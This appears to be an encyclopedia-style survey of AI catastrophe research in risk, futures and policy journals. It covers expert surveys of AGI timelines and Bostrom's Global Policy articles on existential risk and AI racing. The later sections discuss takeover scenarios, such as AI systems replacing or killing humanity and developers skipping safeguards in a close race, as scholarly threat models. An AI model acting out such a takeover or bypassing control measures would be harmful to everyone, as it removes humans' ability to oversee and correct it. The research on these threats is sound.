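# AI Catastrophe Research in Risk Analysis, Futures, Foresight, Global Policy and Technological Forecasting and Social Change

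## The journals and the researchers who brought AI catastrophe to them

Research on AI catastrophe is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) could gravely harm humanity, how likely that is, and what people could do to prevent it. Much of the discussion has taken place in books, on web forums and inside AI companies, but from about 2010 a fairly small group of scholars also published their arguments in peer-reviewed papers. Many of these papers appeared in five journals outside computer science, which cover risk science, futures studies and public policy: *Risk Analysis*, *Futures*, *Foresight*, *Global Policy* and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*.

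The literature is small. For *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They found 3,437 and kept 1,105 for their review. Output rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, though this count still includes some papers that only touch on the subject in passing. About a quarter of each year's documents deal with AI, or roughly 40 a year at the recent rate.

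### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a planetary scale, including harm from which humanity could recover. That term became common after *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, came out in 2008.

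Existential risks are the worst subset of global catastrophic risks. In *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, their introduction to a 2018 issue of *Futures*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh write that what sets an existential catastrophe apart is that humanity could not recover from it. A nuclear war that killed a billion people but left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be existential even if it killed no one.

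Scholars still disagree about how to define global catastrophic risk. Jehn and colleagues say the 2008 definition is the most widely cited and perhaps the vaguest. In *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) add possible markers to it, such as a large and sudden fall in world population or the failure of critical global systems. They also suggest treating extinction separately from existential risk, because claims about lost "potential" depend on assumptions about which futures are desirable. Jehn and colleagues found that most AI documents use the term "existential risk" and focus on extinction without distinguishing it from other catastrophes.

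### The five journals

The Society for Risk Analysis (SRA) has run *Risk Analysis* since 1981, and Wiley publishes it. All SRA members receive the journal, so it reaches engineers, health scientists, economists and psychologists, among others. It covers the assessment, management, perception and communication of risks to health, safety and the built and natural environment. AI is not one of its listed topics. Its editorial board includes Ćirković and well-known risk scholars such as Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff.

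*Futures* dates from 1968, when futures studies was a new field. Futures studies is the academic study of possible futures and of how people imagine and use them. Elsevier publishes the journal, and its readers come from the social sciences, the humanities and professional planning. The editors now want papers on how societies and organisations anticipate the future, and they reject work that only describes a technology or presents a single forecast. Earlier editors may have judged the catastrophe papers of the 2000s and 2010s by other rules.

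Jehn and colleagues call *Futures* the closest thing the field has to a journal of its own, though they complain about its broad scope and its paywall. They group related documents into clusters and write that only the cluster of foundational texts uses *Futures*, while AI papers go to *AI & Society*. That may well be true of most AI papers, but it looks wrong as a claim about all of them, because their AI cluster includes a 2015 paper by Ćirković that appears to be the one he published in *Futures* that year.

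*Foresight* first appeared in 1999, and Emerald now publishes it. Foresight is the applied side of futures studies. It gives governments and firms structured ways to prepare for the future, such as scenario exercises and scans for early signs of change. The journal's readers include planners and consultants as well as academics.

Wiley launched *Global Policy* in 2010, and the journal is edited at Durham University. It is written for scholars of politics, economics and law and for officials who handle problems that cross borders, so a paper on catastrophe there has to interest people who think about treaties and institutions. Researchers from Bostrom's institute at Oxford published at least four articles in it between 2013 and 2022.

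The systems scholar Harold Linstone founded *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 1969 as *Technological Forecasting*. Elsevier publishes it, mainly for researchers in management and innovation who study methods of predicting technical change and its social effects. In its best-known AI paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of jobs might be at risk from automation. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, describes this figure as widely cited and misunderstood.

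All five journals use peer review, in which an editor sends a submitted paper to outside specialists and relies on their reports to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Special issues have guest editors, often researchers on the subject, who choose a theme, invite papers or issue an open call, and usually put the submissions through the same review.

### How risk science differs from futures studies

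Risk science, the discipline behind *Risk Analysis*, usually guides decisions by combining the probability of a harmful event with the size of its consequences. In the simplest version, the analyst multiplies the two for each possible outcome and adds up the results. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any year, and a failure would kill 2,000 people. The expected toll is 0.2 deaths a year. Reinforcing the dam to halve the chance of failure would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths a year, and an official can compare that with the cost of the work.

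Analysts cannot estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe so easily, because there are no past cases to count. They have to build the probability from a chain of smaller events, borrow it from a comparable hazard, or question specialists using a structured procedure called expert elicitation. In 2010, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg of the Oxford institute described a further problem with very small probabilities. If an analyst puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, the chance of a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic is probably far larger, so the estimate is a poor guide to the true risk.

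A futures scholar asked the same question might describe one future in which a single company loses control of a powerful system and another in which many mediocre systems wear down public institutions over decades, without assigning a probability to either. The scholar would then ask what each scenario assumes, who created it and why, and which steps taken now would help in both.

Ideas have moved in both directions between existential risk research and other fields. A special issue of *Futures* on catastrophic threats opened in 2015 with a survey of the public in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which 39% of participants put the chance of humans being "wiped out" within a century at 30% or more. In the other direction, Jehn and colleagues describe how some scholars of existential risk adopted disaster research's practice of dividing a risk into four parts: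 the hazard itself, people's exposure to it, their vulnerability once exposed, and the response. Under this scheme, a modest hazard can cause a catastrophe if it strikes a fragile society that responds badly.

### Three institutes

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 with three years of funding from the Oxford Martin School. The institute lasted nineteen years. Sandberg, a long-serving researcher there, wrote its closing report, which he warns is neither complete nor unbiased. By his account, FHI worked first on the ethics of human enhancement and turned to AI around 2011. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*, which was a bestseller in 2014. At its peak, FHI had about 40 staff.

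The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and declined in late 2023 to renew the remaining contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but concedes that FHI put too little effort into its relations with the faculty. A university spokesperson told the student newspaper *Cherwell* that the decision had been difficult and thanked the research team.

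The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011. Baum matters more to these journals than his institute's size suggests. Jehn and colleagues list him and David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies food supply after disasters, as the field's two most prolific authors. In July 2025 they still counted GCRI among the field's key institutions and described only FHI as dissolved, so GCRI was presumably still operating then.

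The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University began in 2012. According to CSER's *About us* page, its founders were the astronomer Martin Rees, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price, and its first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the administrator of FHI at Oxford, became CSER's founding executive director. CSER was still active in September 2026, when the Institute for Technology and Humanity, a Cambridge body launched in 2023, listed it as one of three research centres. Its director since March 2025 is S.M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war as well as AI, according to the institute's profile *Sonja Amadae*.

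### Why they published there

Researchers could bring papers on AI and extinction to these journals partly because editors in the field had already accepted the larger subject. Futures journals were printing whole issues on the end of humanity before GCRI or CSER existed. In 2003 Peter Seidel edited a special issue of *World Futures* on "survival research" that ran to nearly 200 pages. In 2009 Bruce Tonn and Donald MacGregor filled about 100 pages of *Futures* with papers on human extinction. In 2011 William Halal and Michael Marien reported in the *Journal of Futures Studies* on a survey about a "global megacrisis", with four scenarios ranging from pessimistic to optimistic. In 2007 *Risk Analysis* had also published Jason Matheny's argument for reducing the risk of extinction.

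In *Introduction*, their editorial for the special issue that carried the public survey, Baum and Tonn (2015) note that futures studies had been "especially active" on catastrophe and present the issue as a continuation of that tradition. They thought the existing literature had focused on the moral importance of catastrophes and the difficulty of assigning them probabilities, and had neglected what to do about them. So they sent out an open call to all disciplines and judged the submissions on merit, without trying to balance the topics.

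Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at CSER when they edited the 2018 issue, instead wanted to tie research on existential risk more closely to established communities in disaster response, risk analysis, risk communication and governance, whose expertise they call a "vital resource". That aim is a reason to publish in those communities' journals. Jehn and colleagues would like a free, open journal for the field, but allow that the field may be too small to need one, or may do better by publishing in other fields' journals and building connections there.

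At FHI the pressure came from academia. Sandberg recalls that in the early years, when the institute had only three salaried researchers besides the director, members felt strongly constrained to write papers that were "academically legible". They sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Appointment panels included outside faculty members who wanted output they could understand, and few kinds of academic work are more legible than a refereed journal article. The institute produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007.

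Papers on AI catastrophe may also have gone to these journals because they did not suit machine learning venues, though this is an inference and neither pair of editors gives this explanation. The leading venues in machine learning are conferences, and their reviewers generally look for a new method, an experiment or a theorem. Most papers on AI catastrophe had none of these and instead offered definitions, scenarios, surveys of opinion and policy arguments, which risk and futures journals routinely print. FHI's history fits this reading. It hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012, and as its AI work grew, its members began to publish regularly at AI conferences. Sandberg says they did so partly to answer practitioners who doubted that AI safety had any real science in it.

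The inference explains less about technical researchers, because many of them skipped formal publication. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2022 attempt to gather such work from many sources, which found only a small fraction in conventional academic channels. Much of the rest was on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers post and discuss work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

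Special issues also gave these scholars a place to publish their own work and draw in other researchers. Baum wrote or co-wrote three of the ten papers in the 2015 issue that he edited with Tonn. Many of the papers in the 2018 issue began as talks at the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, which CSER staff had organised. A grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the conference and some of the publications. Baum and Tonn drew attention to several early-career authors who they hoped would go on contributing, and Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted their 2018 issue to help the community of researchers grow.

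## A 2011 survey of AGI researchers in Technological Forecasting and Social Change

In March 2009, two years before he co-founded GCRI, Seth Baum helped to survey researchers at AGI-09, a conference in Washington DC on artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that can deal with the wide range of problems people deal with, unlike most AI programs, which do a single job. His co-authors were Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was working towards AGI, and the sociologist Ted Goertzel. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported that most of the experts expected human-level AI within the coming decades, and concluded that people should give the possibility of its arriving soon "serious consideration".

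### The respondents and the questions

The survey had 21 respondents. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a summary for a popular magazine, lists them by job. Eleven were in academia, six of them PhD students. Six led research at independent AI organisations or information technology firms, and two were researchers at large corporations. The other two were an administrator at a non-profit and a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

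The authors asked when AI would reach each of four milestones:

- passing the Turing test, which they described as holding a conversation well enough to pass as a human;
- solving problems as well as a child in the third grade (about eight or nine years old);
- doing scientific work of Nobel Prize quality;
- going beyond the human level to superhuman intelligence.

For each milestone, respondents gave a best estimate of the date and dates at 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confidence. They then repeated the exercise, assuming that AGI research received $100 billion a year.

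AI Impacts, a non-profit that collects evidence on AI forecasts, reports in its review *AGI-09 Survey* that the median dates for a machine passing the Turing test were 2020 at 10% confidence, 2040 at 50% and 2075 at 90%. A respondent's 50% date is the year by which they think a machine is as likely as not to have passed. Their 90% date leaves a one in ten chance that it will take longer or never happen. With 21 answers, the median is the eleventh in order of date, so 2040 is one respondent's answer and does not mean that half the group was confident of that date.

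The 50% dates come from a question that asked for a "best estimate", which AI Impacts treats as the 50% point. Most answers fit this reading, but one participant seems to have meant something else. A best estimate could instead mean the single most likely year, which falls well before the 50% date if a forecaster thinks the event will probably come soon but might take a century.

The respondents disagreed about the order of the milestones, except that superhuman intelligence would come last or at the same time as the others. Some thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, since a machine that passes has to fake human quirks and hide its superiority. One thought a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing alone, without being as intelligent as a child. A blogger counted the answers in the paper's chart and reported in a 2010 post, also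 titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, that 15 of the 21 respondents expected a machine to pass the Turing test by the 2040s. A significant share answered "never" to at least one question, most often the one about superhuman AI.

### Money and harm

Assuming an extra $100 billion a year in funding moved the predictions by only a few years. Many of the experts thought progress needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people, and several thought so much money would slow the field down by turning scholars into administrators. Goertzel and colleagues judged these views sincere because the respondents would have been the first to gain from the money. That is a fair point, but AI Impacts notes that some respondents saw a figure of $1 billion because of a typo, so the answers do not all refer to the same scenario.

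Experts estimated the probability of a "negative-to-humanity" outcome if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open source project, the United States military or a private company seeking profit. Four experts put it above 60% for all three developers. Most respondents' estimates varied by developer, with only four giving the same figure for all three, but they disagreed about which developer was the most dangerous. Some worried mainly about the AGI itself and others about the people controlling it.

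These are early numbers on a question that scholars later debated in terms of extinction, but they are hard to use because "negative-to-humanity" could cover anything from mass unemployment to human extinction. One respondent predicted that AGI would eliminate most well-paid jobs, which the authors commented would be disruptive but not necessarily bad. Another respondent might have counted the same future as a harm.

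### Sample size and self-selection

Baum and colleagues adapted their questionnaire from a 2006 study in which climate scientists judged the effect of aerosols, tiny particles in the air, on the planet's energy balance. In such studies, analysts usually question a couple of dozen specialists in depth to learn the range of informed opinion and the reasons behind it. By that standard, Baum and colleagues' sample of 21 people is respectable. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, note that 18 of the 21 also answered follow-up questions by email.

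Twenty-one respondents are far too few to support a claim about AI researchers in general. Even if they had been a random sample of some larger group, the usual 95% range for that group's median would run from about the sixth answer to the sixteenth, which covers about half the sample. The sample was also far from random. People who travel to an AGI conference mostly think AGI is worth working on now, and AI Impacts calls them "probably highly selected" for optimism about dates. One respondent, in a blog post with the same title as the magazine article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), wrote that the right people could build AGI in ten years for well under $500 million.

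Goertzel and colleagues had evidence of this bias. They compared their results with a 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, where the respondents were academic AI researchers who mostly did not work on AGI. Asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% said in more than 50 years and another 41% said never. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that "in broad terms" their own results agreed with this poll and with an online survey of 2007. The agreement with the AI@50 poll is hard to see, since 82% of its respondents put the event after 2056 or ruled it out, while the median respondent at AGI-09 gave even odds that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2040.

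Later polls gave similar results. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, collected 170 answers from four groups in 2012 and 2013, and the combined date for a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence was 2040. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, noted that 72 of the 170 answers came from delegates to an AGI conference, who had the highest response rate (64%, against 31% overall) and typically gave earlier dates. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 50% dates of 2040 for the AGI group, 2048 for a conference on the philosophy of AI, and 2050 for members of the Greek AI association.

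Sandberg and Bostrom ran an informal poll at an FHI conference in January 2011 and received 35 responses, a response rate of about 41% (*Machine Intelligence Survey*, 2011). Sandberg, blogging as Anders3 (2011), called it "a small study of a self selected group". He added that people who answer such surveys seem to have similar mental models, and that his results matched those of the AGI-09 survey.

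Better experts might not have helped. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared published predictions and could not distinguish those of experts from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The AGI-09 median for the Turing test was slightly longer, at 31 years.

### Why a forecasting journal took it

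The paper's method suited the journal. Harold Linstone, the journal's founder, had co-edited a standard book on the Delphi technique, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's replies and then answer again. The AGI-09 survey had a single main round, but it also used a structured questionnaire to ask specialists when they expected a technical development. The question about harm was a small part of the survey, so an editor could accept the paper as technology forecasting without taking a view on whether AI might wipe people out. Baum and his co-authors do not explain why they chose the journal, so this account of the fit is an interpretation.

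The same journal published two later papers led by Ross Gruetzemacher, then at Auburn University's business school. The first began as the 2019 preprint *Forecasting Transformative AI*. In the summer of 2018, he and his co-authors approached attendees at random at three AI conferences: the large, mainstream ICML and IJCAI, and a smaller one on human-level AI (HLAI) that included that year's AGI conference. They collected 406 email addresses and got 164 complete responses.

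"Forecasting extreme labor displacement" improved on the 2011 paper mainly by avoiding the terms AGI and human-level AI and asking instead about "human tasks", defined as all the tasks that people are currently paid to do. The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5% of these tasks already, and that it could do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of the tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. Fifteen of the 164 respondents thought that at least one of these scenarios would never happen. The answers about present and near-term feasibility covered the whole range of possible values, and the paper concedes that they had "minimal value for quantitative forecasting".

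Because they surveyed attendees of two kinds of conference, they could measure the selection effect that critics had only suspected in 2011. They regressed the logarithm of each respondent's 50% date, counted in years from the survey, on conference attendance, controlling for job, region and gender. For a single system able to do 99% of tasks, attending HLAI had a coefficient of −0.774. If the logarithm is natural, HLAI attendees expected such a system in a bit less than half the time that the others did. For the mildest scenario, 50% of tasks, the gap was smaller and not significant at the 5% level.

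The preprint's response rates look wrong. It reports 50.6% for HLAI and 37.5% for the other two conferences, which would fit Walsh's observation about keen AGI delegates. But its own counts of complete answers, 45 from 120 addresses for HLAI and 119 from 286 for the others, give 37.5% and 41.6%. On those figures, HLAI attendees were slightly less willing to finish the survey, and their earlier predicted dates reflect who attends such a conference more than who replies.

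The journal version of the study, *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020), had a new title and presented the same survey as research on the future of work, the field of Frey and Osborne's 47% figure. In the preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues had said that by design they drew no conclusions about economic impact. In the published abstract, they urged researchers on the future of work to take "extreme labor-displacing AI" more seriously, because the median respondent saw a 10% chance that AI could do 90% of tasks within 10 years and 99% of tasks within 15. The preprint's median for 99% of tasks was 25 years, or 30 for a single system, so either the analysis changed or one of the figures is wrong.

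Whether AI can do a job is also a very different question from whether it will displace workers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) treats what AI can do and how it spreads through the economy as separate questions, and describes the standard economic models as ambiguous on the second. The 2018 respondents answered only the question of what AI can do.

The journal published the second paper, a research agenda, in 2021. In its preprint, *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) describe a Delphi study on what AI forecasters should work on. They invited 32 experts, of whom 15 answered the first questionnaire and 12 scored the resulting list of questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The question of how to validate forecasts scored highest for importance, at 4.62. Among methods, the experts preferred hybrids of statistics and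 judgement (4.52) to expert elicitation (3.38), though only five or six people scored each of those two.

Parts of the agenda read like criticism of the journal's own 2011 survey. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that predicted dates for AGI lose much of their value because they concern "abstract, poorly defined notions", and that surveys would be more useful on short-term and medium-term questions. They also noted a "dearth" of broader AI forecasting studies in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, which they called the leading academic outlet for technology forecasting, and suggested that AI is harder to model than other technologies. They counted five academic surveys of experts on the subject: the journal's 2011 survey, one of their own, and three others published in an AI journal, an automation journal and a book.

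### The 2011 dates beside later surveys

Since then the main surveys have gone to far more people, mostly researchers who had published at big machine learning conferences. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 of them in 2016 and got 352 responses. They defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues (2022) put similar questions to machine learning researchers in late 2019. The most recent survey of this type covered in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, dates from 2023.

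The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, instead questions the same panel of experts repeatedly. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the panel expected AI to have sizable effects on society by 2040, and the median expert thought it would be comparable to a "technology of the century". This is a forecast of AI's impact, so it gives no date to compare with the others.

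| Asked in | Source | Event | Median 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Baum and colleagues | AI passes the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | AI does most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | about 2061 |
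| 2018 | Gruetzemacher and colleagues | AI can do 99% of paid tasks | about 2068 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | AI does every or almost every human task | 2060 |
| 2023 | *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |

The AGI-09 group looks rather prescient in the table, since its date of 2040 is closer to the 2023 survey's 2047 than the dates from the 2016 to 2019 surveys are. This is probably mostly because the milestones are defined differently. AI Impacts infers from the authors' remarks that they meant a normal social conversation. When respondents asked, the authors told them to assume a one-hour test, because chatbots might game a five-minute one. Today's chatbots can arguably keep up an hour of small talk, which would put that milestone well before 2040, while the events in the lower rows are far more demanding.

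Forecast dates change with the wording of the question, even when the respondents are the same. In 2016 the median answer was 45 years for high-level machine intelligence and 120 years for AI that outperforms people at all jobs, although Grace and colleagues had meant the two questions to be logically equivalent. In the 2023 survey the corresponding gap was more than 69 years, which is longer than the span of 50% dates in the table.

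Of the large groups, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, now expect AGI soonest. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, using a definition with four specific conditions. They too chose to take part, and nobody yet has a track record on this question. The 2011 paper is good historical evidence of what a small, committed research community believed in 2009.

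## Nick Bostrom's articles and the AI governance debate in Global Policy

The surveys in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* were about when advanced AI would arrive. Writers in *Global Policy* mostly assumed it would eventually arrive and asked what governments should do about the worst outcomes. Nick Bostrom, then the director of FHI, wrote three of the main articles, published in 2013, 2017 and 2019. Only the 2017 article is mainly about AI. In the other two he gave the wider reasoning behind his concern, explaining why losing humanity's whole future would be much worse than any other disaster and how a new invention might cause a disaster.

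### Four classes of existential catastrophe

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, grades a risk by its scope (whom it affects), its severity (how badly) and its probability. Existential risks rank highest on scope and severity. Most earlier discussion covered only extinction, so he added three other ways humanity could lose its future. He defines the four classes in terms of "technological maturity", a state in which humanity has close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature it could ever achieve.

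- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses for good or because a stable world regime blocks further progress.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of what it could have achieved, and nobody can put this right afterwards.
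- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

In one of Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation, AI systems replace people and run a rich, capable civilisation, but they are not conscious, so nobody is there to enjoy it.

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, where intelligent life is anything able to develop language, science, technology and a culture that builds on itself. Oddly, this means that if an AI system killed everyone and then built an advanced civilisation of its own, humanity would not have died out, because the system would itself be intelligent life from Earth. The event would count as a flawed realisation, and only for someone who judges the machines' civilisation to be nearly worthless. He accepts that flawed realisation and subsequent ruination depend on value judgements, while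 extinction and stagnation are matters of fact.

### The expected-value argument

Bostrom starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greatest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the lesser war could still have a billion years of history ahead of them.

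Bostrom estimates the size of that history by supposing that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That gives 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each.

Suppose a policy lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ (a hundred million) lives, even though the change in risk is far too small to measure.

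Bostrom thinks 10¹⁶ lives is a very conservative figure because it leaves out settlement in space and minds that run on computers. Including these, he gets at least 10⁵² lives. Even allowing only a 1% chance that this number is right, he says that reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a ...", which is 10²⁰ lives. His own figures give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives. The error makes his claim more cautious than it needed to be, but it is a little worrying that the answer can be wrong by a factor of ten billion without changing the conclusion.

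From these calculations he draws a rule he calls maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an 'OK outcome'", where an OK outcome is any that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, not as a principle that overrides every other moral aim. He distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Because nobody can rule out extinction entirely, the worst case is always extinction, and a follower of maximin might as well just enjoy the time left.

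Maxipok treats all futures without an existential catastrophe as equally acceptable, so it doesn't help choose between a mediocre future and an excellent one unless the mediocre one is bad enough to count as a flawed realisation.

Bostrom's account of why governments do so little to prevent existential catastrophe may be the more useful part of the article for a policy journal. Safety from such a catastrophe is a global public good. Every country benefits whether or not it has paid, so countries tend to spend too little on such goods. The problem is worse here because most of the people who would benefit do not exist yet and cannot compensate the present generation.

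### Tiny probabilities and future people

Multiplying probabilities by values without any limit can let a minuscule chance of an enormous gain outweigh everything else, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. If a stranger asked for your savings and promised to create 10³⁰ happy lives in return, this calculation would favor handing them over unless you were extraordinarily sure he was lying. Bostrom concedes in a note that extremely small chances and infinite values raise "important unresolved issues" for theories like his, and he does not try to resolve them.

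One reply is that the risk may not be small. Bostrom reports that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10% to 20%, though he admits that these estimates depend heavily on subjective judgement. If they are anywhere near right, a large programme by several governments might reduce the risk by whole percentage points, and its supporters would not need to base their case on a reduction of one in a hundred million.

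The reply works less well for a single donor or research paper, whose effect would be tiny and uncertain in direction. Nobody can tell an action that lowers the risk by one part in a hundred million from one that raises it by the same amount. Bostrom warns that governments could use speculative fears to justify aggression or oppressive policing, and that clumsy precautions "could easily be a net increase in existential risk". I think this uncertainty about direction is a bigger problem for the calculation than the small probabilities are.

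The other main objection is about future people. Bostrom assumes that a life has the same value whenever it takes place, and whether or not the person already exists. Many philosophers reject the second assumption, because someone who never comes into existence has not lost anything. If only the eight billion people alive now count, cutting the risk by one millionth of a percentage point saves 80 lives in expectation, and cutting it by a full percentage point saves 80 million. There is still a strong case for policies that would substantially reduce the risk, but Bostrom's claim that even the tiniest reduction is worth more than saving a billion lives depends on counting people who do not yet exist.

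Bostrom offers several arguments for readers who do not share his assumptions. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a project shared across generations. He adds that extinction would frustrate many strong preferences of living people, that most people would probably vote to prevent it after deliberation, and that each generation may have a duty to pass on what it inherited. These are good reasons to think extinction is bad, but they do not show that preventing it outweighs everything else. Bostrom grants that the priority of preventing extinction varies between moral theories, and mentions James Lenman, who holds that it hardly matters when humanity ends, provided it is not too soon.

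### Wiener on rare catastrophes

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University and former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, approached the neglect of catastrophes from the perspective of risk regulation. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), he contrasts such catastrophes with the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource because each gains from taking a little more. Societies can see a fishery shrinking and learn to manage it, but they cannot learn this way from a disaster that has never happened and might leave no survivors.

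Wiener gives psychological and legal reasons for the neglect. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and there is none to recall. Their concern for each victim falls as the number of victims grows. The law deters carelessness by making people pay for the harm they cause, but it deters little when the harm would bankrupt those responsible or kill them along with everyone else. He concludes that the public may worry less than experts about such risks, although it often worries more than experts about familiar hazards.

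Wiener argues that the best reason to act early is that people cannot learn from experience with such catastrophes, and that uncertainty alone is a weaker reason. Bostrom made a similar point in 2013 when he wrote that waiting to see does not work if there is only one chance. But Wiener also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can cause another, so governments have to compare the risks it reduces with the risks it creates. That warning applies to the remedies Bostrom considered in 2019.

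### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

OpenAI began in late 2015 with openness in its name, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, said that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Bostrom examined this claim in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which he had released in 2016 as an FHI technical report. He uses "openness" mainly to mean that developers promptly publish their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas.

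Bostrom judges openness in AI development by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to make sure that whoever holds power through AI uses it for the common good.

Openness probably speeds up progress, because more people can use existing work and researchers duplicate less of it. This is not certain, since firms may invest less in research if they cannot keep the results to themselves. Many would still publish, partly because talented researchers want to show what they can do and prefer employers who let them. Bostrom's best guess is that a laboratory that chooses to be more open will speed up the field somewhat.

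Whether faster progress is good depends on how much weight future people get. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive now has a reason to want superintelligence soon, if it is likely to lengthen lives. Someone who gives future generations equal weight should care more about the total risk on the way to superintelligence. Faster progress leaves less time for work on the control problem. Bostrom expects safety research to gain less from openness than other AI research, because safety researchers would publish most of their work anyway. But superintelligence might also arrive in time to prevent a catastrophe from another source, such as engineered diseases. He considers all these effects of speed fairly weak.

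Bostrom is more worried about racing. If every developer has the same algorithms and code, they differ only in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the front. Suppose the leader finishes an advanced system and then needs six more months to build and test the means of controlling it. It can take that time if it has a long lead, but in a close race the delay may let a less careful developer overtake it.

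More competitors also make it more likely that at least one is reckless. Suppose each team near the front independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 27% with three teams and 88% with twenty.

A close race is a problem even if making a system safe takes no extra time, because safety measures may reduce performance. If a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer with a large lead could use the slower system for a while and spend the time improving its methods or negotiating with others, but a developer with rivals close behind probably could not.

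The weak point in this reasoning is that a lead makes a pause possible but does not guarantee one. A company with a two-year lead might ignore safety and use the time to make money or gain power, and in that case a closer race would have done little harm. Bostrom recognises the danger of a single winner, and he accepts Musk's point that openness makes it less likely that a small group will capture the benefits of AI. He doubts, however, that a world with many powerful AI systems would be safe. If laboratories share code, their systems may share a flaw. Competition among AI systems also does not guarantee that they will serve people. Bostrom points out that competition among early modern humans did little for the other human species that lived alongside them.

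He also worries that a world with many independent powers could not coordinate. His alternative is a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government, so someone can oppose rule by a small group and still want a singleton.

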